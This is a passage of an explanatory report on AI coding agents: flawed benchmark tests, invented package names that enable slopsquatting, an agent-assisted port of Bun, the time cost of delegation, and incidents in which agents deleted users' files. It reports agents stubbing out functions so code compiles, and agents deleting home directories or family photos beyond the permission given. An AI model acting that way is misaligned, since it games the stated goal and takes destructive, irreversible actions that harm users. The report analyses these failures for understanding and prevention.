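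In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to improve the diagrams produced by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the human developer chose. The task description never mentions that name, so an agent could make the improvement correctly and still fail because it called its function something else.

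In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. A second SymPy task describes one missing solution to an equation, but the developers had fixed three separate issues together, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue in the description and failed on the other two. In a later audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI attributes this kind of flaw to the fact that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do.

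The audit covered tasks that models found hard, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. That rate amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI did not audit.

METR's figures seem to contradict this. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small, and the two findings may also be compatible. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a test could reject correct code, while METR asked whether it had done so for these patches. A flawed test still gives the right result when it rejects a bad patch.

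OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain tasks or the human fixes for them, sometimes word for word. One task in Django, the website framework, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the developers had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model with that memory can pass a test that an equally capable model without it would fail. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

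The main lesson for someone using an agent is that each test records somebody's view of correct behaviour, and that view can be too loose, too strict or based on a different request.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code therefore has to name packages, and sometimes it names one that doesn't exist. This false assumption about W is related to the failed imports that Shan and colleagues counted, but it concerns a public registry instead of the user's own disk.

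The newest measurements come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Churilov, an independent researcher, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) and checked every package they named against the live registries. The share of package references that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript.

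The questions came from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, who found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and its rate of 4.8% is now within the range of the commercial models. It is less clear whether commercial models have improved. Churilov's first count gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but it wrongly included correct code that imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it, as well as packages that appeared after he compiled his reference lists. Removing these and other miscounts lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The 2024 study used similar methods without all of these corrections, so its 5.2% may also be somewhat too high.

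Installing an invented package usually fails with an error saying the name can't be found, and the agent or the user looks for another. But both registries let anyone with an email address publish a package under any name not already taken. If a stranger has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the stranger's code can run on the user's machine. Security researchers call deliberately registering such names "slopsquatting".

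Different models invent some of the same names, which makes this attack easier. All five models in Churilov's test produced the same 104 non-existent names, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' models. Only 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered about six months later. One of these had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers away. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

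These rates may not hold for coding agents or for the newer models the providers have since released. The models Churilov tested answered each question once, without tools, whereas an agent can search the registry or react to a failed installation. But looking up a name confirms only that a package exists, not what it does or who wrote it.

### The Bun port

Agents can produce a lot of working code when the request leaves little undecided. Krentsel and colleagues give the extreme case of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the only requirement is the correct sum for every pair of inputs, R can specify it exactly and M can list every pair, so both gaps close for that property. Ordinary software is never that simple, but a port, which translates an existing program into another programming language, comes closer than most work because the old version shows what the new one should do.

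*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs, from one programming language to another. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, wanted to port its 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 copies working at once, and merged the result after 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

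Bun's tests were central to the port. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so they test Bun from the outside and run unchanged on either version. On one Linux system, the suite contains 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only once the whole suite passed on every platform, and he reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test. He also made sure that the tests were running.

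Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the code compiled without errors, but a reviewer noticed that it would release memory another component was still using, and then release it a second time. Sumner also read much of the output and compared it with the old code. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

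Even this project had an underspecified request. At one stage, the goal was to get every part of the program to compile, and Claude took this to include replacing functions that didn't compile with stubs, placeholders that do no real work. The stubs would compile, but Bun needed the real functions. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and says the problem stopped within hours.

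Versions of Claude Code released from 17 June run on the port, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, inspected his copy and found in it the version number of the still unreleased Bun. Prisma, which hosts customers' programs on Bun, chose the Rust version for the public test of its service after running into memory leaks and connection failures with the Zig version. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

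He also lists 19 known regressions, things that the port broke, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Bun's Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. The function also added a file to the list that Bun refreshes when a developer edits a page. The Rust translation used a kind of assertion that the compiler leaves out of the finished release, so page refreshing worked in the developers' debug builds but failed in some cases for users.

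Another regression came from a placeholder. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the agents had set part of its size to a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272. The full test suite still passed, but Bun crashed for some users whose projects reached the new limit.

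## What it costs people to find and fix the errors

A program that crashes the first time it runs usually causes its user little trouble. The error message often names the file and line where it stopped, and nobody has relied on the program yet. Code that is almost right can cause much more trouble, because people start using it before anyone knows it is wrong.

The refund program ignores a second request for the same order and amount, so a customer with two cracked mugs receives €15 instead of €30. If the program crashed on the second request, the error message would lead the shop's developer to the faulty rule within minutes. Instead, it logs no error, and the customer writes a month later to ask where the money is. The developer may check whether the web form lost the request, whether the payment company rejected it, and whether the customer misread a bank statement before opening the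 refund code and finding a rule that looks deliberate.

The developer then has to work out why the rule is there. A person who had written it might remember that it was meant to catch double clicks, but an agent wrote this one, so the developer has to rely on the code, the original request and, if anyone kept it, the agent's transcript. After correcting the rule, the shop still has to search its old orders for other customers it underpaid.

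The evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code is harder to work on in general. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI tools weakened developers' understanding of their code, but also a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended code written with AI help were at no disadvantage. The effort needed to find and fix a fault may depend more on how long it stays hidden than on who wrote the code.

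### When delegating saves time

A simple model shows when it is worth giving a task to an agent. Delegation saves time on average if

T_prompt + T_review + q × T_fix < T_write

T_prompt is the time a person spends describing the task, T_review is the time spent checking the result, and T_write is the time it would take to write the code by hand. q is the chance that the code contains a defect, and T_fix is the average time needed to find and repair one.

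Suppose the shop's developer has to build a new page that lists the month's orders and also change the refund rule, which is in code the developer knows well. The numbers below are invented.

| | List of orders | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Prompting | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reviewing | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chance of a defect | 20% | 30% |
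| Fixing a defect | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Delegating, on average | 21 minutes | 66 minutes |

For the list of orders, delegating takes 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 21 minutes on average, which saves 39 minutes. Delegating would still save 15 minutes if the agent's code always had a defect, because a missing order is easy to spot and quick to fix.

For the refund rule, delegating takes an average of 10 + 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 66 minutes, so the developer loses 21 minutes by delegating. To break even, the chance of a defect would have to fall to 12.5%. If the agent made mistakes just as often, but each one crashed the program with a clear message and took 20 minutes to fix, the average would drop to 36 minutes and delegating would save time.

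Developers can find it hard to notice when an agent slows them down on average. In seven out of ten jobs like the refund rule, the agent's code has no defect and the developer finishes in 30 minutes, 15 minutes sooner than by hand. The other three have defects and take 150 minutes each. The ten jobs take 660 minutes with the agent and 450 without it, but a developer who judges by the typical job will think the agent saves time.

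The model leaves out the mistakes people make in their own code, and a fair comparison would add the time spent fixing those to T_write. It also treats the quantities as independent, although a hasty review lets through more defects, which surface later, when they are harder to trace. Nor does it track whose time is spent. In a company, one person may save time by delegating while colleagues do the reviewing and fixing.

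METR estimated that it would take 26 minutes to bring a passing submission up to standard, which gives a rough idea of real repair times. On those 78-minute tasks, delegation would then save time only if prompting and review took less than 52 minutes. But most attempts failed the tests, and the estimate doesn't cover those.

### What developers say about the time

The most widely quoted figures on almost-right code come from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). The question-and-answer site for programmers asked which problems or frustrations people had encountered when using AI tools, and let them tick all that applied. Of the 31,476 people who answered, 66% ticked "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" and 45.2% ticked "Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming". Some news outlets mixed up the two options. TechSpot, for example, reported that 45% had named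 mostly correct code with subtle flaws as their biggest frustration.

The debugging option is worded as "more time" without a stated comparison, so some people may have compared it with debugging their own code, and others with writing the code themselves. Only the second comparison would mean that they had lost time by delegating. Someone who lost one afternoon to a bad suggestion would also tick the same boxes as someone who loses an afternoon every week.

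In the same survey, about 70% of agent users agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific development tasks. This is consistent with the complaints, because a tool can save time overall even if it often produces code that is slightly wrong.

The respondents aren't a random sample of programmers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part and that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

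Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses. Of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust in AI output, 48.0% said they trusted it when they could easily verify it, 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions, and 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks. In the model, T_review is short when output is easy to verify, so the most common answer describes tasks where delegating is most likely to be worthwhile.

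We can't tell from Stack Overflow's surveys how much trust in AI output has grown, because the answer choices changed. Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI output, a "huge increase" from 31% the year before. In 2025, people chose from a scale running from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks, and some of them might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier.

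Developers also use AI to find and fix errors, which may shorten T_fix. About 73% of respondents to the 2026 survey rated AI useful or very useful for debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

JetBrains, which sells tools to developers, surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026. 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it. Among regular users of AI, 76% also said they wrote code faster. These figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026).

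Atlassian surveyed 1,155 developers and other individual contributors, along with 405 technology leaders. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* reports that 65% of the developers said they spent time correcting AI output that missed the original goal. The share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Atlassian cautions that these figures are self-reported, not measured from systems. The chief technology officer of Atlassian, which sells software for managing work, concluded that the bottleneck had moved to managing the work AI does.

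### A trial with a stopwatch

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR found in a 2025 randomised trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done either with generative AI prohibited or with the developer free to use any AI tool or none.

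The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they used AI, it was mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long they worked on each task, including any changes they made after another developer had reviewed the code. The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

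so a negative S means that AI saved time. After adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks, they estimated S at 0.19, which means that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. At that rate, a task that takes two hours without AI takes about two hours and 23 minutes with it.

Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. After the study, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Their mistake weakens all the survey answers about saved hours, since they were experienced and were judging work they had just done. They may have remembered the quick successes better than the long repairs, as the developer with the refund rule might, but the trial doesn't establish that.

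The 19% also does not isolate debugging, because it combines prompting, waiting, reviewing and fixing. It leaves out faults found after the project accepted the code, though Becker and colleagues expected few of these because the projects had strict standards.

The setting probably favoured writing by hand, because people who know a project this well have a short T_write and strict standards lengthen T_review. Becker and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models would slow down the same developers.

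Newer models have been released since the trial. METR reported a follow-up in February 2026, but it doesn't give a reliable new figure. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, METR warned of selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out, and called its results for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence". A trial like METR's needs developers to do some of their work without AI. If those who rely on AI most refuse to take part, or developers withhold the tasks where it helps them most, the trial will understate the benefit. The 19% slowdown is therefore best read as a result about experts using early-2025 tools on mature projects.

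Other randomised trials had already found productivity gains with older tools. Libnanews' *Developers* describes a 2025 paper that combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those who used GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more tasks a week, though the results of the separate trials were imprecise. The number of completed tasks is a poor measure of software quality, and it can rise if people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided the splitting problem by having developers define the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

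### More code for the same reviewers

He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target, in June 2025, of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project, which colleagues usually review before anyone merges them into the project's code.

The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The company didn't assign AI tools at random, so the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. They then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

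A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and it kept rising with use. The company came close to its target in April 2026, after ten months. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests each reviewer handled roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than human ones, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and so did fixes made after merging.

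The flat rates are good news for the company, but the total repair work may still have grown. At a hypothetical revert rate of 2%, going from 1,000 pull requests to 2,000 would raise the number of reverts from 20 to 40. A revert also happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. The refund rule would count as a success until a customer complained and a developer traced the loss.

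The company gained more output than METR's trial would suggest, but differences between the two studies could explain this. He and colleagues studied newer models, and their developers had months to practise. They counted pull requests, whereas Becker and colleagues timed fixed tasks. They found that the gains were concentrated in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones, and METR's developers worked on large, mature projects. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment.

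Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering work, are less reassuring about errors. By May 2026, they covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* reports that individual developers were still producing more, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Bugs per developer could rise because each developer was producing more code, but that wouldn't explain the rise in incidents per pull request.

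This conflicts with the flat revert rates at the company He and colleagues studied. Part of the explanation may be that teams can respond to a failure in a live service by writing a new fix or changing a setting instead of reverting the code. The company may also have had better safeguards than most. Neither set of figures comes from an experiment, so other changes in how the teams worked may have contributed to both results.

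Other studies differ on whether people look less closely at AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, which suggests reviewers paid less attention.

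*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, and took this as a sign of greater engagement by reviewers. Comment counts may overstate that engagement, because bots wrote about half of all review comments at He and colleagues' company.

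If reviewers do less, T_review falls and delegation appears to take less time at first. But q and T_fix may increase later, and the extra work may fall on someone who never saw the original request.

More code also doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Debugging may account for part of that gap, but so may testing, waiting for approval or deciding what to release. The company that He and colleagues studied could likewise have doubled its merged pull requests without giving its customers twice as many improvements.

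### People who cannot read the code

All of these studies concern people who write software for a living or have at least some programming experience, so they give only indirect evidence about someone like the shop's owner, who can describe a refund button but can't read the code behind it.

Some of that evidence suggests that finding faults depends heavily on experience. He and colleagues cite research showing that it is still mainly experienced developers who can evaluate and debug AI output, and that access to AI widens the gap. In JetBrains' survey, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought AI solutions were slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Beginners may be right, since their own code is probably weaker, but they may also miss faults that an experienced colleague would catch.

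Relying on AI may also make it harder to learn to debug. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an experiment in which programmers completed a task using a software library and then took a quiz about it. Those who used AI scored 17% lower than those who did not, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. People who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who only had it generate code. The participants could all program, so the result may not apply to people who never intended to learn programming.

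In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 16.3% of respondents said they had trouble understanding how or why AI-generated code worked, even though most respondents were professionals. Someone who can't read code at all can judge a program only by what they see it do. The shop's owner can press the refund button and check that the money arrives, but won't see a rule that affects only repeated requests.

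This owner can't do the job by hand, so T_write in the time model becomes the time and money needed to hire a programmer, or whatever the owner loses by going without the button. T_review may be close to zero because the owner can check very little. A program with a hidden fault then seems to save time and money until the fault appears, and T_fix may include a programmer's fee.

The owner can also ask the agent for a repair, but has to describe the fault by its symptoms. Suppose the owner writes, "The customer on order 1003 only got €15 back, but we owe her €30." The agent might remove the rule that ignores repeated requests. The owner tries order 1003 again, sees €30, and thinks the problem is solved. But the program now pays every request, so the customer who double-clicked on a €25 scarf gets €50. If the owner had kept a list of past orders with the correct refund for each, they could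 have run them all again and noticed the extra €25.

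## How agents have deleted files on developers' own machines

The shop's developer can correct a faulty refund rule and pay customers what the shop owes them, but a deleted file with no other copy may be lost even if the user notices the mistake at once. Deletion commands in a terminal usually bypass the Trash or Recycle Bin, so the user can't restore the files from there.

Most of what the public knows about these losses comes from the developers who lost files. Some published a log of the session, while others wrote only a few angry paragraphs, so it is often clear that files disappeared but less clear how.

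### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security firm Cyware, was comparing Google's Gemini CLI with Claude Code. Slashdot quotes him as saying he was "experimenting with vibe coding" and wasn't a developer. He kept his trials in a separate test folder, and he asked Gemini CLI to rename that folder and move its files to another one called `anuraag_xyz project`.

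According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent correctly reported that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there instead. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, treated the command as successful, and went on to move the files. Gupta couldn't find the new folder, and neither could the agent, which eventually reported that it had lost his data.

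Gupta's explanation depends on how the Windows `move` command treats its destination. Like `mv` on Unix, `move` puts a file inside the destination if it's an existing folder, and otherwise renames the file to the destination's name. The rename to `archive` went wrong if a folder with that name already existed, whereas Gupta's agent needed its destination folder to exist.

Suppose a folder contains `notes.txt`, `budget.txt` and `plan.txt`, and an agent moves them one at a time to `..\project`. The two dots stand for the parent folder. The agent acts as though it has created a folder called `project` there, but it hasn't.

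| Command | Result in the parent folder | Left in the original folder |
|---|---|---|
| `move notes.txt ..\project` | A file called `project`, containing the notes | `budget.txt`, `plan.txt` |
| `move budget.txt ..\project` | A file called `project`, containing the budget | `plan.txt` |
| `move plan.txt ..\project` | A file called `project`, containing the plan | Nothing |

The notes and the budget are gone. The plan survives as a file with no extension, which the user may not recognise.

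If a person types the second command, Windows prompts for confirmation before overwriting the existing file. By default, it skips this prompt when the command runs from a batch file (a script of stored commands), which is how an agent's harness might run it. Ending the destination with a backslash, as in `move notes.txt ..\project\`, would also prevent the loss. The destination can then only be a folder, so Windows reports that it can't find the path and moves nothing.

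Such a loss is therefore possible, but it may not be what happened to Gupta. He published a record of the session, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to and calls "purported". Programmers examined the case in a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage. They quote the command `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` from the session, where the asterisk stands for all the files at once. One commenter said that Windows rejects this command if the destination isn't a folder, and prints "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another said that Windows creates the missing folder and puts the files in it. These accounts conflict, but under either one the files wouldn't have overwritten one another.

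None of these explanations fits everything in the discussion:

- If the files had overwritten one another, the last one should have been on the desktop under the name `anuraag_xyz project`. A commenter who went through the output found no such file.
- If Windows had refused the command, the files should have stayed where they were. But the agent afterwards found only subfolders there, and tried to move those separately.
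- If Windows had created the folder, Gupta should have been able to find it.

One commenter guessed that the harness had deleted the files because their destination was outside the project, but offered no evidence.

The record shows Gupta's request, the agent's commands and its fruitless search, but the overwriting is an inference. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had analysed the failure with the help of AI. The failure of `mkdir` is also less certain than most accounts suggest. In its apology, which is weak evidence of what went wrong, the agent said only that the command had "likely failed silently".

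Whatever the exact mechanism, the agent acted as if a folder called `anuraag_xyz project` existed where it was sending the files, and apparently no such folder did. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta's main criticism is that the agent never checked the result of `mkdir` before relying on it. It could have checked quickly by running `dir ..`, which lists the parent folder.

Gemini's optional sandbox, which some commenters blamed Gupta for not using, wouldn't necessarily have saved the lost files. It could have protected the rest of the disk, but the files were inside the project folder, where an agent normally needs write access. A copy elsewhere, or a git commit that the agent left alone, would have preserved them.

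### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home directory

A year later, several developers reported much larger losses with GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports from the week of 14 July. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, said the model had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said it had deleted files it shouldn't have touched.

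On 16 July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, on why Codex had deleted users' files. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when Codex had full access to the machine, with no sandbox and no auto-review (a check meant to catch risky actions). The model would try to point the `$HOME` variable to a temporary directory, and then mistakenly delete the user's real home directory.

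An environment variable is a named value that programs can read. The variable `HOME` contains the location of the user's home directory. On a Mac, the home directory of a user called Ana is usually `/Users/ana`, and it contains her desktop, documents, settings and probably her programming projects. When a command includes a dollar sign followed by a variable's name, the shell replaces both with the variable's value, so `ls $HOME` becomes `ls /Users/ana`.

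Developers can have good reasons to change `HOME` temporarily. Many programs keep their settings in the home directory, so a developer who wants to test one without disturbing Ana's settings can point `HOME` to an empty folder. The program then writes its files there, and the developer deletes the folder after the test.

But a change to an environment variable doesn't reach the whole machine. Each program gets its own copy of the variables from the program that started it, so a change made in one shell has no effect on another. Some harnesses start a new shell for each tool call. In that case, a made-up session on Ana's Mac could go like this:

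| Tool call | `$HOME` according to the agent | `$HOME` in the shell |
|---|---|---|
| `export HOME=/tmp/trial` | `/tmp/trial` | `/tmp/trial` |
| `./run-tests` | `/tmp/trial` | `/Users/ana` |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | `/tmp/trial` | `/Users/ana` |

The agent's transcript shows a successful command that set `HOME` to `/tmp/trial`, but `export` changes a variable only for the current shell and the programs it starts. That shell closes when the tool call ends, and the next one starts with the original value. Nothing in the transcript indicates that the change has lapsed. The `f` in `rm -rf` makes the command run without asking for confirmation.

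The same mistake can occur in a single line, such as `HOME=/tmp/trial rm -rf "$HOME"`. The new value applies only to the `rm` program, but the shell fills in `$HOME` before starting that program. The command therefore deletes the user's home directory, `/Users/ana`, although it appears to delete `/tmp/trial`.

Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, so we can't tell whether either of these happened. 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* describes the fault as reusing variables such as `$HOME` in temporary cleanup commands, which would fit both possibilities.

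In the notation for hallucinated tool calls, the conditions φ(a) for this deletion include that `$HOME` equals `/tmp/trial`. Printing the value with `echo "$HOME"` would show that this is false. The deletion itself wouldn't reveal this, because Ana's home directory also exists and she has permission to delete its contents.

The choice of variable makes the error far more costly. If the agent had stored the location under a new name, such as `TRIAL`, a lost change would have left `$TRIAL` empty, and `rm -rf "$TRIAL"` would have deleted nothing. `HOME` goes back to the one folder that most users can least afford to lose. (A new name isn't a complete protection. With an empty variable, `rm -rf "$TRIAL"/*` starts deleting from the top of the disk.)

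Nothing blocked the command because the users had given Codex full access. In its usual mode, Codex asks for approval before editing files outside the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Vaughan found no reported deletion in which the sandbox or the approval prompts were active. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a small set of public complaints, and Sottiaux's phrase "most commonly" allows for exceptions.

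Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI plans to update the developer message (part of the model's instructions), steer more users towards safer permission settings, and add further safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes the first fix as a change to the developer documentation instead, which would help only people who read it. OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but shouldn't happen even with the protections switched off.

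Sottiaux promised a comprehensive post-mortem within days. His preliminary statement confirms that the deletions happened through `$HOME`, but it includes no log, no count of affected users and no explanation of why the model confused the two directories. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* presents the statement as confirming the incidents that Shumer and others had reported, and according to Techzine, it explains the loss of files on the Mac. That seems likely in Shumer's case, although the quoted statement doesn't name him or anyone else.

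Techzine also describes the fault at one point as clearing the `$HOME` variable, but the damage came from deleting the directory the variable pointed to. Clearing the variable alone would have been a minor nuisance that ended when the shell closed.

Sottiaux called the deletion an "honest mistake". If he is right, the agent had the wrong target, rather than choosing a destructive shortcut without asking. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's system card for the model also describes such shortcuts.

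### Other commands that reached the home directory

Claude Code has deleted users' files by running commands that contained a tilde (`~`), the shell's shorthand for the home directory. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, describes several cases in a blog post. It has a commercial interest in making them sound alarming, and most of its details come from users' reports, but some of these reports include the command that ran.

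In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are project folders, and the last is the user's home directory. The user lost their desktop, documents and keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The command also deleted Claude Code's login details, so the tool could no longer connect to Anthropic's servers. Recovery failed because the computer's solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space.

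Docker suggests possible reasons the model added `~/`, such as copying a pattern from its training data, but admits that nobody knows. The agent may have been wrong about what `~/` meant in that command, or the model may have produced an extra argument unrelated to any belief about the machine.

In an incident reported in November 2025, Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home directory before `rm` started, so the command targeted the home directory instead. The agent was right that nobody needed the folder, but it misjudged how the shell would read the name. `rm -rf ./~` would have deleted the correct folder, because the shell replaces a tilde only at the start of a word.

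Permission prompts don't always prevent this kind of error, because the user may not be able to see which files a command will delete. In October 2025, Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root, the top of the file system, on a Linux system running inside Windows. The command deleted every file he owned and produced thousands of "Permission denied" messages for files he didn't own. Wolak hadn't switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, but according to Docker, the permission system failed to detect what the command would expand to before he approved it.

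Another of Docker's cases involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked it to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. It used terminal commands, so the photos didn't go to the Trash. Davidov recovered them from Apple's iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days.

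### Windows links and 48,000 missing files

An agent can also delete the wrong files even when it names the right folder. Windows has a link called a junction, which looks like a folder but leads to another one. Suppose a developer of stock-market software has a large folder of prices at `D:\live\prices`. To avoid copying it for tests, the developer creates a junction to it at `D:\test\prices`. Both paths show the same files, because only one set exists.

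To rebuild the test environment, an agent deletes `D:\test` and everything in it. If the program doing the deletion recognises the junction, it removes only the link, but if it treats the junction as an ordinary folder, it deletes the live price files too. This mistake is not unique to language models. Python's standard function for deleting a folder tree made it on Windows until version 3.8.

Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in September 2026. The developer wrote on Reddit that the deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (25 September). That is about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone to notice and intervene before most of the damage was done.

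SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the user had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, but while rebuilding a test environment, the agent mistook junctions for real folders and followed them into the live files. The deletion also damaged the project's git database so badly that nobody could recover the file history. Git can restore a deleted file only if its own records survive, and those are normally in a hidden folder inside the project. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

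The evidence for this case is very weak. It all comes from one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted. SC Media UK's article summarizes TechRadar's, so it doesn't provide independent support. Neither article gives the command that ran, so we can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the junctions or used a tool that it wrongly expected to leave them alone. The story's precise figures may have come from the agent itself, so they don't show that it is well documented. Junctions can certainly cause such a loss, but it is uncertain whether they caused this one.

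Earlier in 2026, Codex users had also reported mass deletions on Windows. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user running Codex with GPT-5.4 described losing about 240 GB. The user had moved personal folders such as Downloads and Documents from drive C to drive D. While Codex was downloading the source code of PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, the user asked it to put the code on drive D, which had more space.

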